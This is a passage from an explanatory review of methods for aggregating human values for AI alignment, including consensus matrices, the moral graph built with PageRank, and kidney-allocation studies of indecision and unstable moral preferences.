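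Kemeny's rule also takes more computation. Salas-Molina and colleagues note that finding the best shared ranking is usually NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows a method that is always fast for long lists. The matrix method avoids this because its cells don't have to form a single ranking. Their version can add constraints that require one, but they acknowledge that this may leave the consensus further from people's views.

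### Rankings again, and a Swedish forest

The 2024 extension applied the method to the Dutch energy consultation, which involved more than two values, but used rankings instead of matrices. The researchers had estimated how each of 795 participants ranked five values, based on that person's points and reasons. They took the position of each value in these rankings and looked for the shared positions with the smallest distance to everyone's.

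At p = 1, cost-effectiveness and nature tie for second, and the other three values tie for third. From p = 2 to p = 10, cost-effectiveness comes first and nature second. At p = ∞, all five tie. In that case, a value that one person ranks first and another ranks last comes third, midway between the two, regardless of how the other 793 people rank it.

Aggregating positions can't produce a cycle because it gives every value a number. In the earlier three-person example, each value is first once, second once and third once, so all three values tie at every p. The matrix method, however, gives a cycle at every finite p. The same preferences therefore yield a different consensus depending on how the researcher records them.

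The researchers also combined the tables that show which values matter to each participant for each policy option. At p = 1 the shared table contains only zeros, because no value was relevant to any option for more than half of the participants. The highest share was 45 per cent, for leadership as a reason to let the municipality take the lead. At p = ∞ every cell is 0.5. Neither table would help a council understand its residents, but the average at p = 2 is more informative. It implies that a participant's table contains fewer than three ones on average, whereas the paper's example of an individual table contains 20. The tables that the researchers combined may therefore record only the values that people mentioned.

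Salas-Molina and colleagues did use matrices for a larger case, in which seven people who use the forest near Lycksele, Sweden, for recreation had compared five criteria for a forest plan in pairs. At p = 1, the average gap between a person's answer and the consensus was 1.05 and the largest was 6. At p = ∞, the largest gap fell to 4, but the average rose to 3.03. Combining the two aims kept the largest gap at 4 with an average of 1.13, so the high average at p = ∞ was unnecessary. As with the judgements of divorce, many consensus matrices shared the smallest possible maximum gap, and the solver returned one that was far from most people's answers. The researchers report the gaps but not the consensus matrix, so readers can't tell whether it contained a cycle.

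### When people mean different things by a value

Abia and colleagues argue that combining value systems differs from combining votes. Candidates in an election are the same for every voter, but the meaning of a value can vary.

In the example of two people who put security first but disagree about guns, suppose that widespread gun ownership scores 1 with respect to security for one person and −1 for the other. The shared matrix also puts security first, but at p = 2 or p = ∞ the shared score for gun ownership is 0, so their most important value counts neither for nor against the policy they disagree about. At p = 1, any score from −1 to 1 is equally good.

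Abia and colleagues therefore recommend personal interpretations only when people's views of a value are similar. If the views conflict, they suggest asking everyone to use a shared definition, splitting the value into, for example, public security and private security, or leaving it out of the consensus. In their 2026 work, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues choose a shared definition, which they treat as necessary for comparing people's value systems, and then allow different groups to have different priorities.

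Abia and colleagues also propose comparing decisions. Under "minimal decision divergence", the best shared value system is the one whose preferences among actions differ least from those of the members' own value systems. Two people who order their values differently but favour the same actions would then count as agreeing. This addresses what a council usually wants to know, but nobody had yet built such a method, and it would work better with few options than with many.

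For a city that lets residents decide part of its budget, they suggest a high p to help a minority who need ramps instead of stairs, but p = 1 if a small group only wants to undermine the process. A high p would increase the influence of both groups, because the formula depends on how far people are from the consensus and not on why.

### Allowing several agreements

If people fall into distinct groups, a single consensus may represent none of them. In 2026, Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues proposed a method that lets several agreements form. It replaces the matrix with weights that add up to 1, and sets a limit for each person on how far an agreement may move from their views.

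Everyone starts with their own value system and a link to each person whose views are close enough. In each round, people shift their views towards those of the people they are linked to, but their original views limit the shift, especially on values they give more weight. A link lasts only while the difference between the two people's views is within both of their limits. People who stay connected, directly or through others, eventually settle on a common value system.

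The researchers tested this on 876 Dutch participants and 36 countries from the European Values Study. They didn't ask anyone for a limit. Instead, they measured the distances between all pairs of members and used points in that distribution:

| Limit on distance | Dutch groups | Groups of countries |
|---|---|---|
| Lower quartile | 45 | 11 |
| Median | 8 | 2 |
| Upper quartile | 3 | 1 |
| Maximum | 1 | not tested |

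Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues report that the group agreements suit individuals substantially better than a single consensus does. Some improvement was almost certain, because they measure how close people are to their group's agreement, and having more groups makes it easier for people to be close to one. If everyone formed a group of one, the fit would be perfect. At the strictest limit, the Dutch participants formed one large group and many tiny ones, some with only one member.

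With the median limit, one group of countries leans towards religiosity and the other towards permissiveness. The religious group is mainly Eastern European but includes Italy and Portugal, while the permissive group is mostly Western European. According to the paper, the religious group judges both divorce and adoption by homosexual couples more favourably. The national figures from 2022 show the opposite, so the labels on the two groups' tables are probably swapped.

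Weights can't represent cycles or unranked pairs, so this method loses much of the generality that Lera-Leri and colleagues claimed for the matrix. This doesn't affect the European data, because a pair of weights can exactly represent one comparison between two values. The researchers also say that their limits implement minimal decision divergence, but the limits apply to weights and judgements, and a small change in weights can reverse a decision.

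With several agreements, the council still has to make a choice. One of the eight Dutch groups ranked becoming a major energy supplier first, and another ranked it last. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues suggest the municipality could offer different policies in different areas, which would work only if people with similar values live near each other.

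## Comparisons that depend on context: the moral graph

One person may have different priorities in different situations, just as a town may contain groups with different priorities. Someone might put freedom above safety in ordinary times and safety above freedom in a pandemic. She isn't contradicting herself, but no single order can contain both preferences. Suppose a researcher asks her about the two values equally often in each situation, but doesn't note which situation she had in mind:

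| Form | Likely record | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Total order | One value first | Wrong in one of the two situations |
| Ranking | A tie | Wrong in both |
| Partial order | An unranked pair | Omits two clear preferences |
| Scores fitted to her choices | Equal scores | Predicts an even split in both |
| Graded matrix | 0.5 in both cells | Looks like indifference |

Any of these forms could record the reversal if the researcher kept a separate copy for each context, such as one order for ordinary times and another for pandemics. But comparing every pair of ten values would then take 900 comparisons for 20 contexts, instead of 45 for one. The study of the Dutch energy consultation avoided the extra comparisons by limiting its rankings to one context, energy policy.

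*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) criticises the assumption that a person's preferences are static, complete and independent of context. One alternative it lists for incomplete preferences is the CP-net (conditional preference network), in which a preference about one feature of an option can depend on other features. A CP-net could record that someone prefers a curfew to no curfew during a pandemic and the opposite at other times. But it compares features of options, so it doesn't show which values lie behind the preference.

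A person can reverse a choice without changing her priorities. Someone who would accept a curfew only if it saved at least 100 lives will oppose one that saves two lives in a normal year and support one that saves 5,000 in a pandemic. Keeney's advice to specify amounts would deal with this kind of reversal, but it helps less when the context changes a person's role. A judge may put impartiality above loyalty in court and loyalty above impartiality at home, even if just as much is at stake.

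### Turning an interview into a card

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, propose the moral graph, a structure that attaches a context to every comparison and is meant to guide the training of chatbots. To build one, they recruited 500 people, representative of the United States by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three questions that a user might ask ChatGPT. In the first, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what she should do. In the second, a parent whose ten-year-old refuses to do his homework asks how to make him behave. In the third, a user asks what weapons the rioters at the US Capitol used on 6 January 2021.

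A chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4 then asked what ChatGPT should consider in its answer. People often began with a slogan or a rule, so the chatbot asked what good the rule was meant to achieve, when they had acted on it themselves, or whom they admired for doing so. The aim was to find out what they pay attention to when they choose.

Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, the paper defines values as "criteria, used in choice, which are not merely instrumental". Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend needs one that is open, but that is only a practical requirement. Her wish for a place that suits an intimate conversation counts as a value because it reflects something she cares about for its own sake. A "values card" lists several such criteria under a title. Cards are much narrower than values like freedom or honesty. For example, separate cards related to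 honesty cover the strength of the evidence for a statement, how a listener might misinterpret it, and whether it feels true to the speaker.

One participant began by writing that abortion is murder and that the girl should do what Jesus would want. After several questions, the chatbot produced a card called "Religious Adherence", about helping users follow their religious beliefs. She approved it only for Christians, because she believed other religions were false. When the chatbot asked again, she repeated this condition. It then thanked her for submitting the value but left the card unchanged, so the card omitted the context on which her approval depended.

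Ninety-seven per cent of participants arrived at a card. A program merged cards that would direct someone's attention to exactly the same things, which left 85 distinct values. When the researchers checked the merged cards with participants, 95 per cent felt well represented by theirs.

### What "wiser" means

Participants then judged which values were wiser in a given context, not which they preferred. Under the paper's definition, a person considers value A wiser than value B in a context if, once she has learned to choose by A, she no longer needs to choose by B there. A might clarify what was really important about B, or balance B with other important values.

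GPT-4 picked pairs of values that might fit this definition and, for each pair, wrote a story about someone who moved from one value to the other. In one story, for the context "When motivation is an issue", the narrator used to rely on discipline and felt exhausted. Then a conversation about astronomy made the narrator so curious that hours of study took no effort. Each participant read three stories and said whether the person in each had become wiser. If a majority said that this narrator had, the graph gained an arrow, or edge, from "Inspiring Discipline" to "Igniting Curiosity" in that context.

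The Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*, an October 2023 report on the same trial, describes a stricter rule. Participants could also answer that the person had become less wise or that the two values were unrelated. The researchers dropped an arrow if a substantial minority thought it should point the other way, or if the answers were too scattered.

Formally, a moral graph is G = (S, C, U, V, E):

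- S is the set of scenarios, such as the girl's question about abortion.
- C is the set of contexts, which are short descriptions that a language model writes from the scenarios, such as "When advising someone in distress".
- U is the set of users, meaning the participants.
- V is the set of values, written as cards.
- E is the set of edges. Each records that a user considers one value wiser than another in a particular context.

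Two arrows in opposite directions don't conflict if they belong to different contexts, so the moral graph could represent the reversal between freedom and safety if its arrows meant "preferred to". But they mean "wiser than", which doesn't fit that example. Someone who puts safety first in a pandemic still cares about freedom. She hasn't learned that safety covers everything that mattered about freedom, so neither arrow belongs in the graph.

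The graph could instead include a third value that balances safety and freedom, such as restricting people only as far as the danger requires. Klingefjord and colleagues describe values like this, which show when to put safety above freedom, and draw the idea from Chang's work on more comprehensive values. If nobody suggests a third value that most people find wiser, the graph can't record her two preferences.

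A missing arrow between two values is also ambiguous. It can mean that participants thought neither value was wiser because both matter in their own way, as with igniting curiosity and fostering a healthy family environment. But participants may also have disagreed or been unsure, or the researchers may never have asked them to compare the two.

### How PageRank picks a winner

To find the leading values in each context, the study used PageRank, a method that Google's founders and two colleagues developed for ranking web pages. A page scores highly if other high-scoring pages link to it. In a moral graph, each value passes some of its score along its arrows to the values that people consider wiser:

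score(v) = (1 − d)/n + d × Σ score(u)/out(u)

The sum covers every value u with an arrow to v, out(u) is the number of arrows leaving u, and n is the number of values. The number d, often set at 0.85, is the share of the score that travels along the arrows. If a value has no outgoing arrow, the share it would have passed on is split equally among all the values.

Suppose people compare five values in the context of advising a city during a pandemic. They judge proportion (restricting people only as far as the danger requires) wiser than freedom, safety or fairness alone. They also judge accountability (proportionate limits that officials must justify in public) wiser than proportion.

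| Value | Incoming arrows | Score | Score without the arrow to accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom | 0 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Safety | 0 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Fairness | 0 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Proportion | 3 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| Accountability | 1 | 0.38 | 0.13 |

Accountability wins with a single incoming arrow because that arrow comes from proportion, which receives support from three other values. The study's designers wanted this effect. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning*, which set out the plan in August 2023, defends it with an example in which Alice thinks Betty's value is wiser than her own, and Betty thinks the same about Carla's. Alice's vote for Betty's value can then also count for Carla's, because Alice has endorsed Betty's judgement on the matter. *Power in Liquid Democracy* (2026) uses PageRank in a study of a similar process, in which voters delegate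 their votes to one another.

Alice might admire Betty's value without trusting Betty to judge Carla's. The argument for transitivity is even weaker for the trial, because participants judged stories about values that other people had put forward, and those who consider accountability wiser than proportion may never have lived by either. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that they assume transitivity, and say it seems to hold for at least one step but needs more research.

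The winner can also depend on d. In the example, proportion wins if d is below two-thirds, because less of its score reaches accountability. The 2023 plan included a similar setting for how far to follow the arrows. Raising that setting shifts the advantage from values that people voted for directly to values at the end of a chain.

PageRank turns the graph back into a ranking and loses the same information as other rankings do. In the example, freedom, safety and fairness get equal scores, although nobody compared them with one another. Equal scores can also hide a cycle. In *BallotRank* (2026), which adapts PageRank to elections, three candidates in a cycle get equal scores.

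Sen's idea of a maximal option suggests instead keeping every value that has no outgoing arrow. In the example, this also selects accountability. Without the last arrow, it would keep both accountability and proportion, whereas PageRank would put accountability joint last. This rule preserves gaps in the ordering, but it may leave a chatbot with several values and no way to choose among them.

### What participants said

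According to the paper's abstract, 89.1 per cent of participants felt well represented by the process, and 89 per cent thought the final graph was fair even if their own value didn't come out as the wisest. The paper describes the second figure inconsistently. In the main text, participants saw their own value with two neighbours, one that others considered wiser and one they considered less wise, and 89 per cent agreed that theirs was in a fair position. In an appendix, 89 per cent of people with a "less wise" value endorsed the winning value ahead of their own. That is a much stronger claim, since someone can accept a result as fair and still prefer her own value. Participants also saw only three of the 85 values when they answered, so they weren't judging the whole graph.

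About 70 per cent said they had learned something about other people's values, and 75 per cent gained respect for other participants. The researchers also ran two comparison studies, each with 300 people, on Pol.is, a platform where people submit statements and vote on them. The moral graph process scored higher on every question the researchers considered relevant. However, none of the participants had used a chatbot trained on the graph, and the Meaning Alignment Institute expected satisfaction to fall once moral graphs had consequences that some people disliked.

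Klingefjord and colleagues also claim that PageRank moves expert values up the ranking. They found 60 conversations in which participants mentioned having had or considered an abortion. The most common value in these, "Informed Autonomy", appeared in 22 per cent, or about 13. As more people took part, it rose in the PageRank order but fell slightly in a count of direct votes. This fits their claim, but one value in one scenario is little evidence that expert values usually rise.

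Another result seems to conflict with the claim that values depend heavily on context. Participants saw cards from all three scenarios and selected those that would be wise to apply in their own. They chose cards from their own scenario 38.2 per cent of the time and cards from the others 38.3 per cent. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the cards apply to new situations. It could also mean that the scenario made little difference to which cards people approved. But the program showed each participant cards that resembled their own value, which may have hidden differences between scenarios.

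### How stable was the graph?

The final graph had 100 edges and only one small cycle, which the researchers ignored when they calculated the winners. They left out about 4 per cent of comparisons because of conflicts they couldn't resolve. The 2023 report gives a different count. In that count, 71 possible edges had enough votes to consider, and two were eliminated because voters disagreed about their direction.

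The scarcity of cycles is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks. The 85 values form 3,570 pairs, so 100 edges cover less than 3 per cent of them, and an even smaller share if each context is counted separately. GPT-4 also chose which pairs to compare and wrote each story to make the change seem like a gain in wisdom. A better test would show some people the reverse story, in which someone exhausted by chasing every new interest discovers discipline. If they found that convincing too, the edge would reflect the storytelling more than the values. Klingefjord and colleagues accept that the model may bias the results, and suggest replacing its stories with real ones from participants' conversations.

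There are also few answers per edge. If all 500 people judged three stories each, they gave 1,500 answers, or at most 15 per edge on average. Under the simple majority rule, eight people out of 15 could create an arrow, and in the pandemic example a single arrow moved accountability from joint last place to first.

The paper reports only one trial, so it doesn't show whether the same arrows and winners would reappear with different people. In an online discussion of the study, *New paper on aligning AI with human values*, one reader's biggest question was what would happen to the results if the process changed in sensible ways. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024), a review of ten projects including this one, gives some reason to expect different results. It reports that many of the teams found public opinion changing frequently, even from day to day.

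### Who decides what counts as the same context?

A language model writes the contexts, and participants see them when they judge an edge. When a chatbot later uses the graph, a model describes the current conversation and looks for edges with a similar context. Someone must decide how broad a context should be. If "during an epidemic" covers both a bad flu season and a deadly pandemic, people may seem to disagree only because they imagined different situations. If every disease and city has its own context, few people will have judged edges in each one. Klingefjord and colleagues say that language models already identify contexts well, but even a model that labels conversations consistently may group situations that people would treat differently.

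Some conflicts remain even when everyone has the same context in mind. The researchers expect disputes in which one group must lose to appear as cycles, because each group will claim that its own value is wiser. Their process cannot resolve these disputes, so they suggest giving the groups separate chatbots or using another method, such as voting. But a simple majority rule would not always show such a dispute as a cycle. If 60 per cent of participants belong to one group and 40 per cent to the other, it produces an arrow in the larger group's favour. The stricter rule from 2023 would leave the arrow out, which protects the smaller group better but gives the chatbot no guidance.

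### Adding reasons to the order

In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue that preference orders leave out reasons as well as context. Suppose one community ranks free speech above content moderation because open debate helps people find the truth, while another ranks them the other way because harmful speech threatens people's dignity and safety. The two orders show only that the communities disagree, just as two orders of ice cream flavors would show a difference in taste. If the reasons are included, each community can respond to the other's, and they may find a position that meets both concerns.

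The paper calls for "thick models of value", which set conditions on what can count as a value without specifying which values people should hold. For example, a model might include only things that people consider part of living well, or require a new value to improve on an old one. The moral graph does both. Respect for the other person might improve on both honesty and tact, because people can use it to decide when each should come first.

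Edelman and colleagues use the 2024 trial as a case study. They concede that thick models are still mostly theoretical. They also leave open whether the process would work with larger and more diverse populations, and what mathematical guarantees it could offer.

The moral graph only partly supplies the reasons behind its comparisons. Participants read a reason in each story, but each edge records only a context, two values and a judgement. Two people may agree that curiosity is wiser than discipline, one because it makes children happier and the other because it improves their marks, and the graph would show the same arrow for both.

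## When people cannot answer: organ allocation and trolley cases

In the moral graph trial, people could answer that two values were unrelated. Most studies built on pairwise comparisons use forced comparisons, in which a person must pick one of two options even if she finds them equal or can't decide. She also judges one case at a time, although she may care about the pattern across many decisions. These are the strongest objections to the method, and researchers have examined them mainly by asking people who should receive a kidney when two patients need one. The questions compare patients, not values, but researchers can use the answers to estimate how much weight a person gives to considerations such as years of life or the needs of children.

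### Choosing to flip a coin

McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Indecision Modeling*, asked two groups the same 15 questions about which patient should get a kidney. The 60 people in one group had to choose a patient, while the 62 in the other could also choose to flip a coin, which they did in 275 of their 930 answers, or about 30 per cent.

A researcher who wants a winner from such data could ignore the coin flips, or count each one as half a vote for each patient. Neither reproduces what the forced group did:

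| Group and method | Share of votes for the less popular patient |
|---|---|
| Forced to choose | 16.6% |
| Coin allowed, coin flips ignored | 11.3% |
| Coin allowed, each flip split in half | 22.7% |

If the two groups were otherwise alike, about 70 per cent of the coin flips would have been votes for the more popular patient had people been forced to choose. People who flip a coin therefore often lean towards one patient but would rather not act on that leaning.

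Suppose two patients need a kidney and are identical except that one has three alcoholic drinks a week and the other has four. McElfresh and colleagues report that people overwhelmingly choose the lighter drinker when they have to choose, but that most flip a coin when allowed to. A system trained on the forced choices would learn to refuse someone a kidney over one drink a week, which most of these people were unwilling to do.

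### Five explanations of indecision

Why would someone decline to choose? McElfresh and colleagues turned several ideas from philosophy, psychology and economics into mathematical models. Each model gives every patient a score and sets a threshold, and the person flips a coin in one of these situations:

- The two scores are close together.
- The two scores are far apart. This seems odd, and the researchers included it for completeness.
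- Both scores are low, so neither patient seems a good choice.
- Both scores are high, so both patients seem to deserve the kidney.
- Neither patient is better by a large enough margin on every feature.

The researchers tested the models on 132 people. Each person compared 40 pairs of patients who differed in age, drinking and number of dependents, and could flip a coin instead of choosing. Twenty-six people never used the coin. For the other 106, the researchers fitted each model to half of the person's answers and tested it on the rest. The best model attributed indecision to close scores for 29 people, two high scores for 22, distant scores for 11 and two low scores for 8. A neural network, which does not explain the indecision, did best for 30 people, and simpler models did best for the remaining 6.

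The common assumption that people are undecided only between nearly equal options thus fits about a quarter of this group. The model closest to incomparability, which requires an advantage on every feature, was not the best fit for anyone. This is weak evidence against incomparability, because the model counts only a patient's worst disadvantage. Even a huge advantage elsewhere can't make up for it, and few people refuse trade-offs so completely. Twenty answers are also too few to distinguish between models that predicted new answers about equally well.

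### The same question on another day

Benavoli and colleagues predict that a person who must choose between options she can't compare will sometimes reverse her choice. To see how often people do this, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues asked people the same kidney allocation questions in up to ten sessions over two weeks, changing only the order of presentation (*On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, 2024). The larger of their two studies included 52 people. People departed from their own usual choice at most 1 per cent of the time when nearly everyone agreed on a patient, but 12 to 14 per cent of the time on three controversial pairs. All but 5 of the 52 changed their answer to at least one repeated question.

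Trolley cases, in which someone must decide whether to sacrifice some people to save others, give similar results. Boerstler and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong in which 8 to 20 per cent of participants switched between saying that the person should and should not make the sacrifice.

Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main reason people changed their answers. On one controversial pair of patients, people took 13.7 seconds on average when they went against their usual choice and 9.1 seconds when they repeated it. They wavered most when the weights estimated from their answers gave the two patients similar scores. But those estimates partly depended on the repeated questions, so a person who wavered on a pair would automatically get closer scores for it.

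*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, avoided this problem by estimating the weights from other questions. It followed 404 people through three to five sessions, and they changed their answers 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the pair. Again, they changed more often on pairs whose two options scored almost equally under their own weights. More than 1,400 people started the study, and those who stayed for at least three sessions and passed every attention check may be steadier than most.

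The Bradley–Terry formula predicts this pattern, since it makes choices less reliable as scores get closer. Unstable answers alone therefore don't rule out a single scale. They also don't show whether the person is indifferent between the patients or torn between them.

Some people may really be changing their minds. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every pair of patients. The predictions matched on 80 per cent of pairs when both models were of the same person, only slightly more than the 73 per cent for models of two different people. But models fitted to simulated answers from a perfectly consistent rule matched on only 89 per cent, so about half of the apparent change in a person's preferences comes from the difficulty of estimating a model from 60 answers.

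In the larger study, many people relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have been tired, or worked out what they thought was important. An analyst would want to discard the change if it came from tiredness and keep it if it came from reflection, but Keswani and colleagues argue that the analyst can't tell which from the choices alone.

### Language models rarely hesitate

Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, compared people's answers with those of language models from 2024 and early 2025. The main comparison used eight patient profiles, one for each combination of age (30 or 70), drinking (one drink a month or five a day) and health (no other major problems or skin cancer in remission). An earlier study had asked 289 people to choose between the patients in all 28 pairs. The researchers put the same pairs to each model 30 times and ranked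 the profiles by how often each was chosen.

People and models agreed on the top two profiles and the bottom two. Among the profiles in between, people tended to put youth ahead of light drinking, while many models did the reverse. Some models also followed something close to lexical priority. The two DeepSeek models preferred the younger patient whatever the other features were, and Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose the lighter drinker. People generally favoured the young, but could still choose an older patient over a young heavy drinker who had had cancer.

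Those 289 people could not say they were undecided, so the evidence on indecision comes from a separate experiment with 14 questions and an option to flip a coin. People used the option across most of the questions, whereas the models hardly used it. Claude 3.5 Haiku flipped a coin more often than the other models, but much less often than people. Replacing the coin with "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference overall.

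Further training helped only in part. Dickerson and colleagues trained four open models on 30 answers from each of 132 people. The models then flipped a coin much more often, but more than 60 per cent of their coin flips were in cases where the person had chosen a patient, and they missed more than 75 per cent of the person's own coin flips. Some of these errors were unavoidable, because people differ in when they flip a coin and the input described only the two patients, without identifying who was answering.

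### Adding up the evidence for each side

In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025), 20 people explained aloud their choices about which patient should get a kidney. One participant said "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision" about having to choose between a patient who would gain 10 years of life and had a dependent, and a patient who would gain 20 years and had none.

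In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) reread these interviews and found signs of indecision in 18 of the 20. This figure probably overstates how often people cannot decide, because the signs included hedging and self-correction, and because two of the three pairs in each interview had often made people waver in an earlier study. Still, the finding suggests that people can notice and report their own indecision.

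Their explanation is that one person can hold several priorities that pull in different directions. The model works as follows:

1. Each priority has a weight, and the weights add up to 1.
2. In a given case, each priority favours one answer by some amount, or favours neither.
3. The person multiplies these amounts by the weights and adds up the evidence for each answer separately. Call the totals s⁺ and s⁻.
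4. If s⁺ + s⁻ is below a threshold, she is indifferent, because nothing she cares about gives her much reason to choose.
5. If the sum is large enough, she compares it with the difference between s⁺ and s⁻. She prefers the answer with more evidence if the difference is at least a certain fraction of the sum. Otherwise she is in conflict.

Suppose someone cares equally about saving as many people as possible and about protecting her family. A trolley will hit either her mother or 1,000 strangers. Each priority fully favours a different answer, so each side gets 0.5. If the trolley will instead hit either a plastic bag or an old sandwich, neither priority applies and both totals are 0. With both thresholds set at 0.25, the results are:

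| Which to save? | Evidence for the first | Evidence for the second | Sum | Difference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 strangers or her mother | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | conflict |
| A plastic bag or an old sandwich | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | indifference |
| 1,000 strangers or 10 strangers | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | preference |

A model that gives each option a single score uses only the difference between the scores, which is zero in both of the first two rows. It therefore predicts an even split in each and represents a tragic choice the same way as a trivial one. Flanigan and Si prove that the Bradley–Terry model and Thurstone's model are special cases of theirs, in which both thresholds are zero and every case can be judged by each priority alone.

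The conflict also persists after small changes, as in the small-improvement argument. With weights of 0.55 for numbers and 0.45 for family, slightly more evidence favors the strangers, but the difference of 0.1 is too small to count as a preference. A preference requires at least five-thirds as much evidence for one side as for the other.

But the model doesn't always separate conflict from indifference. Suppose someone counts having a child to care for as worth exactly ten extra years of life. She would find the two patients in the interview exactly equal, and one extra month for either would decide her choice. That is ordinary indifference, but the model would label it conflict because there is strong evidence on each side. The model can avoid this only if her threshold for conflict is zero, and then it can never label her as conflicted about anything.

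### Priorities about a whole rule

Some priorities apply to a set of cases rather than to any single case. For example, a person may want a transplant system to give different groups a proportional share of kidneys. Whether the next kidney should go to someone from group A then depends on who received the others. In Flanigan and Si's model, priorities rank whole decision rules, so a person asked about one case has to consider what the rule might do in all the others.

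Take a rule that allocates two kidneys. For each one, a patient from group A competes with a patient from group B, and the person answering wants each group to get half. The score for this priority is minus the sum of the squared gaps between each group's share and its target. One kidney each scores 0, and two for the same group scores −0.5. A researcher asks who should get the first kidney:

| Where the second kidney goes | Score if A gets the first | Score if B gets the first | Gain from choosing A |
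|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Group B | 0 | −0.5 | +0.5 |

The gains average to zero, so her wish for equal shares gives her no reason to choose either patient. The same is true when the researcher asks about the second kidney, so her answers look like those of someone who doesn't care about equal shares. Flanigan and Si prove that whenever the evidence balances like this in every case, no number of case-by-case questions can reveal how much weight the priority has.

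A weaker priority can then determine what a program learns. Suppose someone gives 90 per cent of the weight to sharing two goods equally between two people, and 10 per cent to helping the one who is her relative. Her answers reflect only the second priority, so a program that learns from them will give both goods to the relative. By her own priorities, that rule scores 0.10 and an equal split scores 0.95.

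If the balance is not exact, her answers reflect the priority, but in a misleading way. If the targets in the kidney example were 55 per cent for group A and 45 per cent for group B, the gains from choosing A would be −0.4 and +0.6, which average +0.1. She would tend to choose A for both kidneys, and a program that treats each answer separately would infer that group A should get every kidney.

These results depend on how people imagine the other cases. The calculation gives equal weight to every possible rule as a background, including rules that give everything to one group. People may instead have the current system in mind. Some participants interviewed by Keswani and colleagues objected to using criminal records because this could worsen existing biases, which is a concern about a particular background. People may also remember their earlier answers and try to balance them. A researcher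 could also state the background, such as by saying that group A received 70 of the last 100 kidneys. In each of these situations, a wish for proportional shares could affect the answers.

The objection is to asking about single cases, so pairwise comparisons of rules avoid it. Someone who chooses between a rule that shares the kidneys and a rule that gives both to group A will reveal her priority in one answer. A preference matrix that compares fairness directly with efficiency also avoids the problem, but it is open to Keeney's objection to comparing values without amounts. Flanigan and Si suggest asking people to describe their priorities in words, translating the descriptions into formulas, and using comparisons only to estimate the weights. They haven't tested this, and the translation may be difficult because "proportional" can mean several things even to the person who says it.

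### What forced answers cost in simulations

To estimate the harm done by forced answers, Flanigan and Si simulated people who choose among five candidates with five features each. Each person had one priority per feature. A learning program picked the questions it expected to be most informative and assumed that the answers followed the Bradley–Terry model. When the simulated people were undecided, they followed a different rule. The researchers measured the resulting losses as a share of the gap between the best and worst available choices:

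| What the person does when undecided | Average loss | Loss in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Follows the most important priority that clearly favours one side | 1.1% | 17% |
| Picks the candidate most like herself | 2.6% | 39% |

The learned weights were also wrong by 14 to 24 per cent of the largest possible error. This hardly matters for a typical decision, because slightly wrong weights usually select the same candidate. It matters more if someone reads the weights as a description of what the person values, or if one very bad decision would be unacceptable.

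In a second set of simulations, people could say they were undecided. With both thresholds at 0.4, the program needed about 25 questions to bring the total error in the weights below 0.05, out of a maximum of 2. When people had to choose, and their answers followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly, the error was still 0.16 after 100 questions. A program that threw away the undecided answers did worse, with an error of 0.34.

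An answer of "I can't decide" can narrow down the weights more than a forced choice does. In the trolley case with the mother and the strangers, suppose the program starts with no information about the weight on saving the greater number, which can be anywhere from 0 to 1, and answers contain no random error. A forced choice of the strangers shows that the weight is at least 0.5, which leaves half the range. If the threshold for conflict is 0.25, a report of conflict shows that the weight is between 0.375 and 0.625, which leaves a quarter of the range.

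Giving people separate options for indifference and conflict, instead of a single "undecided" option, made almost no difference to the speed of learning. The model's central distinction between indifference and conflict therefore matters more for understanding a person's answers than for predicting them. Forced answers did better when indecision was most widespread, but only on the assumption that undecided people's answers still follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly.

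All of this evidence comes from simulated people who have exact weights and follow the response model that the program assumes. They report indecision honestly, and random error never affects whether they report indifference. Every answer therefore gives the program some error-free information that real people would not provide, and part of the gain may depend on it. The program also chose its own questions, and the benefit could be smaller if a survey chose questions at random. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) similarly concludes that how well it works to let a program choose questions depends on the program's assumptions about people's preferences and on how much their answers vary.

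### The case for forcing an answer

A kidney has to go to someone, and Boerstler and colleagues point out that the patients care who gets it even if the person deciding is indifferent between them. A survey with many undecided answers may describe people's views accurately but still leave a hospital without a policy for its hardest cases.

People may also claim to be undecided because deciding is tiring or unpleasant. Flanigan and Si acknowledge that this could make their simulations too favourable to reports of indecision. McElfresh and colleagues suggest that some people flip a coin largely to avoid a difficult decision, and perhaps personal responsibility for it. A forced question makes such people think about the choice and can reveal leanings that a coin flip hides.

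A person who chooses a coin flip may be undecided, or may have concluded after careful thought that a lottery is the fairest way to allocate a kidney between two people who both need it. In the second case, the person has made a decision about procedure, and it would be a mistake to model the choice as uncertainty about the patients.

A survey could ask people to pick a patient, then ask whether they would rather have left the choice to chance, and why. The forced choice would show which patient they lean toward, and the follow-up would show whether they think anyone should act on that preference.

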